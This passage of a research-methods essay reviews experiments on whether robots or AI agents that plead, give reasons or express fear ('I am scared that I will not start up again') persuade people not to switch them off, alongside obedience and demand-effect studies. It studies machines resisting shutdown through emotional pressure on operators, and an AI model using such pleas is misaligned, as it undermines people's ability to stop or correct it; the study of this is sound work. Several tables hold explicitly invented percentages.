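Langer and colleagues argue that people often follow a script in which a favour plus a reason leads to agreement, without considering the content of the reason. They consider it only when the favour takes more effort. If people respond to machines in this way, any second sentence that sounds like a reason could increase compliance, whether or not it mentions fear. A researcher could test this by adding an arm in which the machine says, "Please do not switch me off, because I have to stay on."

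The photocopier results only weakly support the idea, though. Each cell of the table has only 15 to 25 people, and one of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis. Andrew Gelman (2024) calculates in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* that the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 points overall, with a standard error of 11. For small favours the increase was 33 points, with a standard error of 14, but this was one of many comparisons the researchers could have emphasised. Even the difference between small and big favours is uncertain, at 33 points with a standard error of 19.

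*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), a partial replication, did not find the same pattern. Experimenters again asked to use copying machines, and people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". In two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, reasons under the requester's control produced less agreement than the requests from the original experiment, and neither study replicated the original result. Folkes concludes that people consider the content of a reason. Langer's group replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a more modest claim than the popular one that the word "because" is enough to get agreement.

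Keeping a faulty machine running is probably a big favour for an operator. Even in the original experiment, an empty reason made no difference to whether people agreed to big favours. Reasons can also be hard to classify. The example of feeling sick both gives a practical explanation and invites sympathy.

Tests with AI systems have also had mixed results. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, gave users of a nutrition recommender a real explanation, an empty one or none. Users trusted the recommender about as much with empty explanations as with real ones, but with only 30 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a difference. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the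 AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none.

Longer messages can also put people off in an emergency. In one of the pilot studies in *More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024), 50 people ranked six ways a robot might back up an instruction, such as giving a statistic, explaining the background or repeating itself. Repetition received the most top rankings both when the robot was leading people out of a fire and when it asked them to unplug another robot's internet cable. Participants often said they valued brevity. But a version with added information ranked higher on average than repetition in both situations. Participants were also predicting what would convince them, and did not have to act on it.

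*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect of reasons. The researchers gave 165 people a series of moral dilemmas. Some participants first heard answers from what they believed was an AI, but was actually a hidden person playing recordings. Most of these answers went against what people normally consider right. One group heard only the AI's verdict, while another also heard one or two sentences of justification, for instance that an option "preserves more lives". The group that heard reasons conformed 0.80 standard deviations more.

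Participants in this experiment answered both aloud and on a private form. In a group that faced a unanimous human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. So people who agreed with the AI were probably not just being polite to it. An operator who is given a reason may likewise change her mind about whether a shutdown is wise, rather than just do the machine a favour.

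The justified verdicts were both longer and more informative, and Venerina and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make an AI seem more human. So a neutral reason could change what people think about the machine's mind, even if it mentions no feeling. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the paper describes the measure unclearly. The researchers derived their reference answers from a control group that heard no advice, yet they count closeness to those answers as conformity with the AI.

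Together, these studies suggest that C − B could be positive, zero or negative, depending on the reason. If the neutral reason in arm C is so weak that it annoys people, D − C will overstate the effect of fear. Testing several neutral reasons would be safer than relying on one.

### Evidence on feelings

Few experiments compare a robot's expressed feelings with an unemotional message. In *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2019), two robots used ten strategies to compete for influence over 200 participants' estimates of how many jelly beans were in a jar. According to University of Toronto Engineering, the emotional robot told people that it would be happy if they used its guess. The logical robot said that its computer vision system could detect the number, and pointed repeatedly at the jar. Another strategy was a polite request, with "please" and "thank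 you". The emotional strategy narrowly beat the logical one.

The difference was clearer in a follow-up experiment, *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction*. One robot used either emotion or logic while the other behaved neutrally. The emotional strategy had significantly more influence than the logical strategy or the neutral behaviour.

This is the closest evidence to D − C, and it suggests that an expressed feeling can add something. But the messages differed in other ways. The emotional robot hinted at what people should do, while the logical one only described its abilities, which people could doubt. The two robots also made different gestures. People had little reason not to please the robot, since only a guess about jelly beans was at stake. The effect could be much smaller for an operator who may have to answer for the consequences of letting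 a machine's expressed fear influence her, and these experiments did not test fear.

Another design removes the problem of voice. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), a hidden researcher posed as a chatbot on the website of a charity for homeless animals and typed scripted messages. The chatbot used either an emotional or a logical appeal, with or without a personality. This compares the two appeals well, but without a bare request, a difference could mean either that emotion helped or that logic put people off. Also, donors moved by the emotional appeal may have felt sorry for the animals rather than the chatbot.

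### Can a request be neutral?

An obvious objection to the five messages is that arm B cannot exist, because a machine that asks to stay on seems to want something, and a machine that seems to want something can easily seem to have feelings. One participant in the 2018 experiment said she had left the robot on "because Nao said he does not want to be switched off". She had inferred this wish from the robot's plea, since it had never said that it wanted anything.

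The objection holds for B − A, which should not be described as the effect of politeness alone, but it is much weaker against D − C. The machine makes the same request in both arms, so both imply the same wish before the words "I am scared" are added, and the difference estimates the effect of adding them. In the invented example, this was 8 points. Feeling might account for more of the total, up to all 28 points, if the request and the warning also worked by making people feel sorry for the machine. Even then, a company that deleted the expression of fear from its system's messages would reduce failed shutdowns by only 8 points.

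The reverse problem affects arm E, because people can hear a feeling as a request. A guest who says "I'm cold" may be asking someone to close the window. In a separate experiment, Saunderson and Nejat gave people scenarios in which robots asked for favours directly or indirectly, and people were more willing to help after an indirect request. "I am scared that I will not start up again" may therefore work partly as an indirect request. A researcher could test a feeling without an implied request by having the machine express a fear that the operator can do nothing about, such as "I was scared during yesterday's storm."

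Requests also differ in how strongly they imply a wish. Computers have long displayed notices asking people not to turn them off during an update, and few users think the computer is pleading. A researcher could compare an impersonal notice ("Please do not switch off this unit") with a first-person request ("Please do not switch me off") and a stated preference ("I would like to stay on"). A separate group of readers could rate how much will and feeling each version conveys, so that the rating task would not influence the participants deciding whether to switch off the unit. If the impersonal notice kept as many people from switching it off as the first-person request did, the implied wish would probably matter little. But people might also obey the notice because they assumed it came from the manufacturer or their own IT department.

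## Authority: whose instruction is being followed

People judge an instruction partly by who gives it, and a switch-off experiment has several possible authorities. The experimenter runs the study and announces what happens next. The machine may have some authority because it has been coaching the participant or has a title. The participant's role also comes with rules, such as "help the researchers" or, in the warehouse, "shut down any agent that places duplicate orders".

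A machine's plea to stay on puts these authorities in conflict. A participant leaves the machine on if the pull of the plea is stronger than the pressure she feels to switch it off. Counting the participants who leave it on shows how often the plea is stronger, but not how strong either influence is. A mild plea against a half-hearted order could produce the same count as a desperate plea against a firm one.

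Comparing the plea with silence doesn't solve this. In the 2018 experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, the difference between the two groups depends on the announcement both heard, and a firmer announcement might have nearly eliminated it.

### An offer or an order

The 2018 announcement, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot," was barely an order. Horstmann and colleagues later asked participants to rate this sentence from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice). The average was 2.92, close to the middle, but this doesn't show that most people found the sentence ambiguous, because the ratings varied widely. Their standard deviation was 1.55, whereas answers spread evenly over the five points would give 1.41. A spread that wide requires at least 45% of participants to have chosen 1 or 5. Many people had a definite view of what the experimenter meant, but they disagreed.

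Someone who heard the sentence as a request had to disappoint either the experimenter or the robot, while someone who heard it as a free choice could grant the robot's request without disobeying anyone. Three of the 14 people who left the robot on gave this as a reason. The paper does not give separate ratings for these 14. Such ratings would be hard to interpret anyway, because participants rated the sentence after deciding, and those who had spared the robot had a motive to remember a free choice.

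The instruction's weak wording can't be the whole explanation, because 41 of 42 people still tried to switch off the silent robot. But it may explain how a fairly weak plea could outweigh the instruction.

Other experimenters were much firmer. Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, ran a robot version of Milgram's obedience experiment with 20 students and employees of a Dutch university. The experimenter told them beforehand to raise the voltage after every mistake, even if the robot refused to continue, then stayed in the room and urged anyone who wanted to stop to go on, up to three times. The robot shook its arms, asked participants to stop ("Please, please stop"), gave a reason ("My circuits cannot handle the voltage") and expressed pain ("the shocks are hurting me"). All 20 still went up to 450 volts, compared with 40% in the corresponding version of Milgram's experiment,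 which used a human learner.

In the second experiment in *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008), the experimenter handed each of 25 students a hammer and said, "You must now kill the robot." The robot was a small crawling one that could not speak. If a student hesitated, the experimenter repeated that killing it was absolutely necessary for the study, and would have stopped only after three refusals in a row. Horstmann and colleagues report that all the students obeyed.

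The pattern across these experiments seems to be that nobody resists a firm order but some people resist a soft one. The Debrecen experiment doesn't fit this pattern well, because about a third of the students left the robot on despite a plain instruction, at least by the researchers' broad count.

| Experiment | What the experimenter said | What happened if people hesitated |
|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues, 2005 | Continue the shocks even if the robot refuses | Up to three urgings from an experimenter in the room |
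| Bartneck and colleagues, 2007 | Switch the robot off (by walkie-talkie, after written notice) | No further pressure |
| Bartneck and Hu, 2008 | "You must now kill the robot" | Repeated insistence |
| Horstmann and colleagues, 2018 | You can switch the robot off if you would like to | No further pressure |
| Őrsi and colleagues, 2024 | Turn the robot off after the task | Reassurance that this would not harm the robot |

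Even a perfect pattern across these experiments would be weak evidence, because nobody randomly assigned people to one experiment or another. The experiments also differed in the robot, what it said, what people were told to do to it, and what the researchers counted as a refusal. Smashing a toy with a hammer is quite different from pressing a button on a robot that has just talked about its birthday. The groups were also small. Even if none of 20 people refuses, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 17%.

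### Changing only the order

Better evidence comes from an experiment without robots. In *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023) told participants that the study was about what destruction feels like. Each person had to drop seven live flour beetles, one at a time, into a modified coffee grinder and press the button. A hidden compartment kept the beetles safe.

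The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. In the demand group, the experimenter gave the instruction. If a participant objected, the experimenter replied, "Follow my instructions. I am responsible." After a second objection, the experimenter said that the purpose of the experiment made it necessary to proceed. In the control group, the experimenter said almost the same things but added that the decision was the participant's own.

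| People who followed the instruction | Demand group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 22 of 23 (96%) | 7 of 22 (32%) | 64 points |
| Second experiment | 22 of 31 (71%) | 11 of 30 (37%) | 34 points |

The 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 43 to 85 points and 11 to 58 points, but both estimates exceed the 28 points by which the robot's plea changed behaviour in 2018. Two switch-off experiments with identical pleas could therefore get very different results just because one experimenter sounded more insistent.

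The experiment involved beetles rather than robots, and participants in the control group not only received no order but were explicitly told they could refuse. Those who objected were told this again. A neutral instruction that did not mention duty or freedom might have produced a rate somewhere in between.

The wording also seems to matter more when people are reluctant. In the second experiment, everyone in both groups ground coffee beans. With beetles that had already died, 97% of the demand group and 83% of the control group complied, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). If a plea makes people reluctant to switch off a robot, the strength of the order should affect people who hear the plea more than people who face a silent machine. An experiment that gives everyone the same order cannot detect this interaction.

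Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar (2024), working in Belgium, ran into the same problem while preparing *When the brain says “No!”*, a brain-imaging study of disobedience. Participants lay in a scanner and heard orders to give, or not to give, another person a mildly painful shock. They earned five cents for each shock they gave. In pilot studies nobody disobeyed, and the participants later said they hadn't dared to in an experiment at a hospital.

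The researchers then added to the instructions the words "you are not obliged to follow my instructions" and a statement that the decision was ultimately the participant's. Each part of the main experiment had 56 people, of whom 53 refused to give a shock at least once in one part and 55 in the other. The pilots came before the main experiment, so this was not a randomised comparison, but it suggests that a building can work as an authority cue and that briefly telling people they may refuse can counteract it.

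### Orders or a shared purpose

A firmer order may be effective for reasons other than being an order. Milgram thought that people who obey enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible. In *Questioning authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney argue instead that Milgram's participants showed "engaged followership", meaning they continued because they identified with the scientific project and wanted it to succeed.

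The main evidence comes from the four prods that Milgram's experimenter used on reluctant participants, which ran from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". In later versions of the experiment by the psychologist Jerry Burger, 64% of people continued after the first prod, 46% after the second, 10% after the third and nobody after the last, the only one that was clearly an order. But anyone who heard the last prod had already resisted the other three, so these figures do not show that its wording caused people to refuse.

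In *Nothing by mere authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney removed this confound by giving each participant only one of the prods. They asked 100 people online to choose a negative word for each of 30 groups shown in photographs. The first picture showed the Ku Klux Klan and the last a family walking in a park, so the task became steadily more unpleasant. After each picture, participants read their prod and could click to continue or stop. Separate raters had judged how much each prod sounded like an order.

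| Prod (25 people each) | Sounds like an order (1 to 7) | Average number of pictures reached | Reached the last picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please continue" | 2.5 | 21.7 | 24% |
| "The experiment requires that you continue" | 4.1 | 26.9 | 64% |
| "It is absolutely essential that you continue" | 4.6 | 23.0 | 56% |
| "You have no other choice, you must continue" | 5.3 | 19.5 | 44% |

The appeal to the experiment worked best on both measures, the average number of pictures and the share of people who reached the last one. The direct order had the lowest average, but more people reached the last picture with it than with the polite request (44% against 24%, a gap that could be chance). How much a prod sounded like an order had almost no correlation with finishing (0.05). Haslam and colleagues conclude that people do not naturally obey orders, but these results don't support a claim that strong.

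The prods that referred most to science were also the ones that sounded most like a justification. "The experiment requires that you continue" may have worked because people cared about the science, or because it gave them a reason of any kind. No one pleaded with participants to stop, whereas Milgram's learner did. The prod "You have no other choice" also appeared just above a button marked "Click to Stop", which contradicted it.

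FORRT's teaching resource *Obedience to Authority* describes a 2014 meta-analysis of Milgram's own variations. Obedience changed most when a variation affected how legitimate the scientific enterprise seemed. This fits engaged followership, but it would also fit plain deference, because people are more likely to defer to an authority they consider legitimate.

The beetle experiments count partly against both theories. People who had followed the instruction felt more responsible for destroying live beetles than for destroying coffee beans, which is hard to reconcile with an agentic state. But the appeal to the study's purpose persuaded few people. Across the two control groups, 42 people heard both prods, and by subtraction about eight of them then killed the beetles. Götz and colleagues had the impression from recordings of the first experiment that most obedient participants felt obliged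 to comply and did not share the experimenter's enthusiasm. They suggest that people who have begun a joint task find it hard to let the other person down.

The debate matters for switch-off experiments because a purpose may strengthen an order as much as a firm tone does. The 2018 announcement gave participants no purpose, since a delay while data is saved is no reason to switch off a robot. Participants also believed that the study was meant to improve the robot's interaction skills, so those who wanted to help might have thought they should leave it on. In the hammer experiment, the experimenter explained that the robot would pass its inferior genes to the next generation unless the participant destroyed it. A researcher who compares an offer made without a reason to an order given with a good one is changing both the type of instruction and the reason for following it.

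### When the machine has authority

People may also obey a machine because they think it has the right to tell them what to do. A few experiments have had robots give the instructions. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), either a professor or a robot told participants to give electric shocks to a person in the next room. Each group had 20 participants, and two in each withdrew, according to the news service Science in Poland. So 90% obeyed in both groups, but with groups this small the true rates could differ by nearly 20 points in either direction. The participants may also have been obeying the university that had put the robot there.

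Robots did worse in a less dramatic setting. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) asked people to find hostile vehicles in blurry radar images. Participants could practise until they felt ready for a test. The first four times they tried to move on to the test, a coach called Alex urged them to keep practising, at first with "Please continue with practice" and finally by calling practice "absolutely essential". The fifth attempt ended the session. The researchers measured the time between the first and fifth attempts.

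The first study had 60 civilians, and the second had 91 cadets at the United States Air Force Academy. Alex was either a person, a Nao (a small humanoid robot), a modified Roomba vacuum or, in the second study only, a Baxter (a humanoid robot about six feet tall).

| Coach | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
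| Baxter | not tested | 7.8 minutes |

People practised two to three times as long with a human coach as with a robot. The differences between the robots were not statistically significant, so looking human or being large gave a robot no detectable advantage. Civilians continued somewhat longer with a coach in the room than with one on a screen (15.6 minutes against 11.7), but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.054).

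Neither study had a group without a coach, so it is unclear how much of the eight to eleven minutes was obedience. The task was hard and the fake scores were only just above the pass mark, so some people would probably have gone back to practising after a simple "Are you sure?" on the screen. The human coaches may also have had authority of their own. In the first study the coach was one of the researchers. In the second she was a fourth-year cadet at a military academy, where seniority matters, and most of the participant pool were in their first year.

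Haring and colleagues suggest that people might comply less if reminded that the robot has no feelings to hurt. That may be good advice for people dealing with a robot that pleads, but the coaches in these studies never mentioned feelings, and the studies did not test such a reminder.

Authority can make a robot less persuasive. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, had a robot suggest answers in attention and memory tasks and measured how far people changed their own answers. The robot had more influence as a peer than as an authority, and more when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties. The researchers suggest this may be because people do not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, find it domineering or feel that it threatens their autonomy.

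But the two roles differed in more than rank. According to University of Toronto Engineering's *humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, the robot with authority acted as the experimenter and was the only "person" participants met. When the robot was a peer, Saunderson acted as the experimenter and introduced it as a helper. This human endorsement may have made the peer robot's suggestions more credible. Only 32 people took part. The aversion to the authoritative robot seemed especially strong among men.

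These results make it less likely that the untitled robot in the 2018 experiment persuaded people by seeming to outrank them. They are weaker evidence about a machine that an organisation has actually put in charge of something. In all these studies, the robot asked people to continue a task the researchers had set, so following it did not mean defying anyone else. A machine that asks to stay on after someone has ordered its shutdown needs enough authority to override that order.

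Researchers have studied the rules of the participant's own role least. Cadets learn to respect a chain of command, yet they followed the robot coaches for about as long as civilians did. In Debrecen, students who had been the robot's superior in a tile game left the robot on about as often as the other students did. But the game was over by then, and having been in charge of it does not obviously give a student the right to decide whether the robot stays on.

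### Controls for authority

The simplest control is to give everyone the same order in the same way. Tricoche and colleagues recorded each order in six slightly different versions, which kept the timing exact while letting participants believe the experimenter was speaking live. A switch-off study could use a single recording. The researcher should also decide in advance how the experimenter will respond if someone hesitates, and log every repetition of the order. Haslam and colleagues note that Milgram's experimenter departed from his script to reassure doubtful participants. Bartneck and Hu wanted to count how often their experimenter had to encourage each student, but a camera fault left two thirds of the recordings without sound.

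A fixed order makes the groups within a study comparable, but it doesn't show whether the result would survive a different order. For that, the researcher has to vary the order's strength and cross it with the message. In this example, all the percentages are invented:

| Order | Left on after a bare request | Left on after a request with fear | Effect of fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can switch it off if you like." | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
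| "Please switch it off now." | 8% | 14% | 6 points |
| "You must switch it off now." | 2% | 3% | 1 point |

A researcher who used only the first order would correctly report that fear mattered in that experiment, while one who used only the last would correctly report that it hardly did. None of the three orders gives a reason, so a stated purpose could be tested as a separate factor. Raters should check beforehand how binding each order sounds, as Haslam and colleagues did with Milgram's prods.

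A researcher can test the machine's own authority by attributing the same words to different sources. A participant might read "Please leave the agent running" on a screen, signed by the agent, a manager or the IT department. If the agent's signature works as well as the manager's, rank probably matters little. A narrower test would keep the agent as the source and change only its title, from "stock assistant" to "stock manager". Source labels also change how much participants assume the source knows, because a manager may know something about the orders that the agent does not. The researcher should ask participants how well informed each source seemed and how much right it had to decide.

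Removing the experimenter from the room could make a plea look stronger because it also weakens the order. Milgram's participants were less obedient when the experimenter was out of the laboratory. Participants may also not believe that nobody is watching. Horstmann and colleagues told theirs that the experimenter could not see or hear them, but the experimenter then offered help to 11 people visibly struggling to switch the robot off. These people had already tried to switch it off, so the help did not affect the main result. A better test would compare an order from a person in the room with the same order from a computer, with the same pleas in both cases. The researcher could also give participants a written rule, such as "You alone decide whether the system stays on", and see whether the plea works differently when no order opposes it.

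Finally, the researcher can ask participants whom they thought they should obey. A single scale from request to free choice covers only the experimenter. The researcher could instead ask separately what participants thought the experimenter and the machine each wanted, what their own role required, and who had the right to decide. These questions should come after the decision so they don't influence it, though participants may then adjust their answers to fit what they did. Comparing average answers across the randomly assigned groups would at least show whether participants noticed a firmer order or a grander title.

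The answers would also identify people who knew that the experimenter wanted the machine off, thought the experimenter had the right to decide, and left it on anyway. Deference to the machine would not easily explain their choice. If they were much more common after a plea that expressed fear than after a bare request, the fear would explain their choice better than a weak order would.

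## Demand effects: doing what the study seems to want

*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) defines the demand effect as the difference between what a participant actually does and her "natural" action. The natural action is what she would do if she had no wish to please the experimenter.

A demand effect of the same size in every group would not distort a comparison between groups. Let *f* and *s* again be the shares of people who leave the robot on after the full plea and after silence. Let *f\** and *s\** be the shares who would do so without any wish to please, and *d*₁ and *d*₀ the demand effects in the two groups. Then:

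f − s = (f\* − s\*) + (d₁ − d₀)

Random assignment does not remove the last term, because the plea itself can give people an idea of what the study is about. If the true effect of a plea were 18 points and another 10% of those who heard it spared the robot to please the researchers, the measured effect would be 28 points.

Three other motives can look like a demand effect to an observer, and social desirability is the easiest to confuse with one. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, describe it as a bias towards answers that look good by ordinary standards, whether or not they suit the researcher.

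| Motive | What the participant might think | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand effect | "They want to show that people spare robots." | Learning that the researchers expect the opposite |
| Obedience | "They told me to leave it on." | Withdrawing the instruction |
| Politeness | "It asked me nicely." | Removing the request |
| Social desirability | "I would look heartless." | Making the choice anonymous |

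These tests are imperfect, because elaborate precautions to make a choice anonymous may themselves suggest that the researchers expect people to behave badly. Acting on a guess about someone's wishes is also not always a bias. De Quidt and colleagues point out that an experimenter sometimes stands in for a real authority, such as an employer, and the response to perceived wishes may then be part of what the researcher wants to measure. For example, an operator at work might keep an agent running because she thinks her manager would prefer it.

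### Why participants help

Martin Orne came to study demand effects through hypnosis. He wanted to know whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter, so he needed a task that people who were not hypnotised would refuse or soon abandon. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes how hard it was to find one. The researchers gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away the participant's watch and promised to return "eventually". The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did.

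The researchers then made the work pointless by having participants pick up a card after each sheet, with instructions to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. Participants still went on for several hours, and said afterwards that they had thought the task was a test of endurance or something similar. These were informal pilot studies with three or four people in a group, so they can't show how common such persistence is.

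Orne explained this behaviour by participants' respect for science and their wish to be useful to it. They try to work out the study's true purpose and support its hypothesis. He called all the cues that help them do so "demand characteristics", including campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner, the laboratory and the procedure itself. He also thought people respond to these cues largely without being aware of it.

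People can also behave differently in a laboratory because they feel safe there. In an experiment Orne and Frederick Evans published in 1965, people carried out requests that looked dangerous to themselves or others, such as handling a venomous snake or throwing acid at an assistant. Orne later wrote that participants in such situations correctly assumed that the researchers had taken appropriate precautions.

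This assumption could make a plea less effective. A participant who hears that a robot may never start again can reason that no university would let a visitor ruin an expensive machine, and so switch it off without guilt. The warehouse employee can't assume this, so she may be more reluctant than the participant to switch off an agent that warns of damage. The laboratory result would then understate the effect of a warning at work.

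Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked people why they had agreed to harm a robot. Each participant spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot, which performed tai chi, pretended to vacuum and helped with a shopping list. Later the experimenter handed over safety goggles and a metal mallet, said the robot would break but be easy to repair, and asked for "one hard hit on the head". The experimenter answered objections with "It's just part of the experiment," and counted three objections as a refusal. When a participant stood up to strike, the experimenter stopped the task and began an interview.

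Of the 65 people interviewed, 62 had agreed to hit the robot, 44 of them without protest. Thirty-seven of the 65 said they had not wanted to do it but believed it was an essential part of the experiment. Seven were curious about the claim that the robot was "shatterproof", and five were excited at the chance to smash it. Two mentioned the power of authority, and one had not wanted to be rude. One participant said they would have refused if the experimenter had made the same request at home, about her own robot.

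The 37 answers reflect different motives. Some people said they had to do what they were told, which is closer to obedience. Others did not want to spoil the research, which is what Orne meant by being a good subject. The experimenter who had asked for the blow also conducted the interview, and "I did it for your research" is a comfortable answer to give her. One researcher did most of the coding, because a second coder read only six transcripts and fell ill before the two could discuss their differences.

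The interviews suggest that many people will act against their own inclinations for the sake of a study. They do not measure a demand effect on sparing a robot, because Pepper did not plead and the experimenter gave an explicit instruction. Helping the researchers meant harming the robot with the mallet, whereas a participant facing a pleading robot has to guess which choice would help.

### A plea as a hint

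Orne noted that if researchers give the same test twice with a treatment in between, even "the dullest college student" realises that they expect a change. A sudden plea makes the researchers' expectations at least as easy to guess. In the 2018 experiment, a robot that had been asking about pizza and pasta said that it was scared. That sentence was no help in planning the week, so a participant could infer that someone had written it to see how she would react. When the robot stayed silent, switching it off may have seemed like a routine end to the session. Only one of the two groups therefore received the hint, so *d*₁ and *d*₀ could easily differ.

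People can still disagree about which answer the researchers want. One participant may spare the robot to look kind, while another may switch it off to look rational because she suspects the researchers are testing whether a machine can fool her. Similarly, in the mallet interviews, six people wondered whether the instruction was a joke, four wondered whether it was a test of their morality, and three thought of Milgram's obedience experiments. One participant explained that you want to comply in an experiment, but if it might be an experiment on compliance, you no longer know the right thing to do.

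Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey a study's purpose "effectively but not obviously". He thought that people who become fully aware of what the experimenter expects may "lean over backwards to be honest" and bias the result in the other direction. A melodramatic plea might therefore persuade fewer people than a restrained one, even if both aroused the same pity. Opposite reactions can also cancel out, so an average demand effect of zero would not show that everyone had behaved naturally.

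### Hiding the purpose, and finding out what people guessed

Researchers often try to prevent demand effects with a cover story. *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (Orne, 1969) calls some of psychologists' deceptions "ingenious, sometimes even diabolical". But a cover story only replaces one guess about the study's purpose with another, and the cover story in the 2018 experiment may itself have encouraged people to spare the robot. Many people also expect to be deceived. One of Orne's participants told him, "Psychologists always lie!" Deception can also upset participants. When the mallet participants learned that they would not have to hit Pepper, 13 felt tricked, and some called themselves gullible or stupid.

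A suspicion probe is a question, usually asked at the end, about what the participant thought the study was for. Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance" here. The participant knows that admitting too much insight could make her data useless, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose the data, so neither pursues the matter. A leading question such as "You didn't suspect anything, did you?" encourages the participant to say no. Open questions from someone who did not run the session would probably get more honest answers, and Riddoch and Cross show how varied the answers to open questions can be.

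Even an honest, correct answer at the end doesn't show that the person knew the hypothesis when she acted. In the surveys by Mummolo and Peterson, 33% of the people who received no extra information picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Some were right by chance, since random choice would succeed about 15% of the time. Others may have worked it out only when they saw the list.

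Excluding everyone who guessed the hypothesis can add bias. A plea gives people more clues to the hypothesis than no plea does, so the researcher would exclude more people from the plea group, perhaps the most perceptive ones, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. Mummolo and Peterson avoided this problem by sorting people by their guesses about one experiment before running a second, unrelated one. Among people who had received no hint, the second experiment's effect was 6 points larger (standard error 4) for those who had guessed the first experiment's hypothesis. Even if demand caused that whole difference, it would have raised the average effect only from about 18 points to 21.

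Orne's remedy was the quasi-control, a group that helps the researcher learn what the experiment conveys to participants. In one version, people learn about the whole procedure without going through it and say how they think participants would behave. Suppose 30% of participants leave a pleading robot on, but people who only watch a video of the procedure guess that 5% would. If participants shared that guess, they had little reason to think they were expected to spare the robot, so a demand effect would be an unlikely explanation. If the observers guessed 30%, the result would be ambiguous, because participants might have done what they thought was expected, or the observers might have correctly predicted the effect of a real feeling.

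Hypnosis researchers also check for demand effects by asking people who are hard to hypnotise to pretend to be under hypnosis. Hypnosis and Suggestion (2014), a website about this research, explains that these people will try to please the experimenter as much as the hypnotised participants do, so a wish to please cannot account for a difference between the groups. Researchers running a switch-off study could ask some people to act as if the robot's fear had moved them. If observers could not tell their pauses and nervous laughter from those of ordinary participants, such behaviour would be weak evidence of pity.

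People who don't know they are in a study can't change their behavior to please the researcher. A company could randomly vary the message that its agents display when an employee tries to stop them, and record how often the employee goes through with it. De Quidt and colleagues note that researchers can study only a limited range of questions this way. The company would also have to justify experimenting on its staff without their knowledge and making it harder to stop a system that may be malfunctioning. It also couldn't tell from a log of button presses why anyone hesitated.

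Automation can reduce cues from the experimenter's voice and manner, but it cannot remove the hint in the robot's plea itself. Suissa, Kumar and Edan (2023), in *Can Robotic Experimenters help improve HRI Experiments?*, had either a person or a wheeled robot with a screen guide 33 students through a short exercise session led by another robot. The robot experimenter made fewer errors, and students rated its sessions as more fluent. Ratings of comfort, trust and other qualities did not differ significantly, though with groups of 18 and 15, only large differences would have shown up. The researchers did not measure demand effects. In a switch-off study, a robot that told people to switch off another robot would raise new questions about whose side it was on, so an ordinary computer would be a better choice. Suissa and colleagues acknowledge that a screen could have done everything their robot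 did.

### Bounding the effect

De Quidt and colleagues deliberately created demand effects in both directions, in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks from behavioural economics. Their weak hint told people, "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" do more, or less, of something than they normally would. Their strong hint began, "You will do us a favor if you" do more, or less. If these explicit hints are stronger than any hint already present in the study, people's natural behaviour should lie between the results of the "more" and "less" hints.

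In one task, people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Some earned one cent per 100 points and others no bonus. These are the approximate average scores with the strong hints:

| Hint | No bonus | One-cent bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Work less hard | 1,020 | 1,796 |
| None | 1,364 | 1,904 |
| Work harder | 1,620 | 1,968 |

Without hints, the bonus appeared to add about 540 points. To find the lowest plausible effect, the researcher assumes that demand inflated this difference as much as possible, and compares people with a bonus who were asked to work less hard to people without one who were asked to work harder (1,796 − 1,620 = 176). The opposite pairing gives the highest plausible effect (1,968 − 1,020 = 948). Even the lowest figure is above zero, so a wish to please could not easily explain the whole effect of the bonus. With the weak hints, the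 range was much narrower, from 530 to 588.

The same method could test whether an expression of fear protects a machine. All the percentages in this example are invented:

| What participants read beforehand | Left on after a bare request | Left on after a request with fear |
|---|---|---|
| "We expect people who read this to switch the machine off more often than they normally would." | 14% | 24% |
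| No statement | 18% | 30% |
| "We expect people who read this to leave the machine on more often than they normally would." | 21% | 35% |

Without a statement, fear adds 12 points. The lower limit is 24 − 21 = 3 points and the upper limit is 35 − 14 = 21 points. Fear probably has some effect, but a researcher couldn't say whether it is small or large. If the first statement had produced 19% instead of 24%, the lower limit would be −2 points, and demand alone could explain the result.

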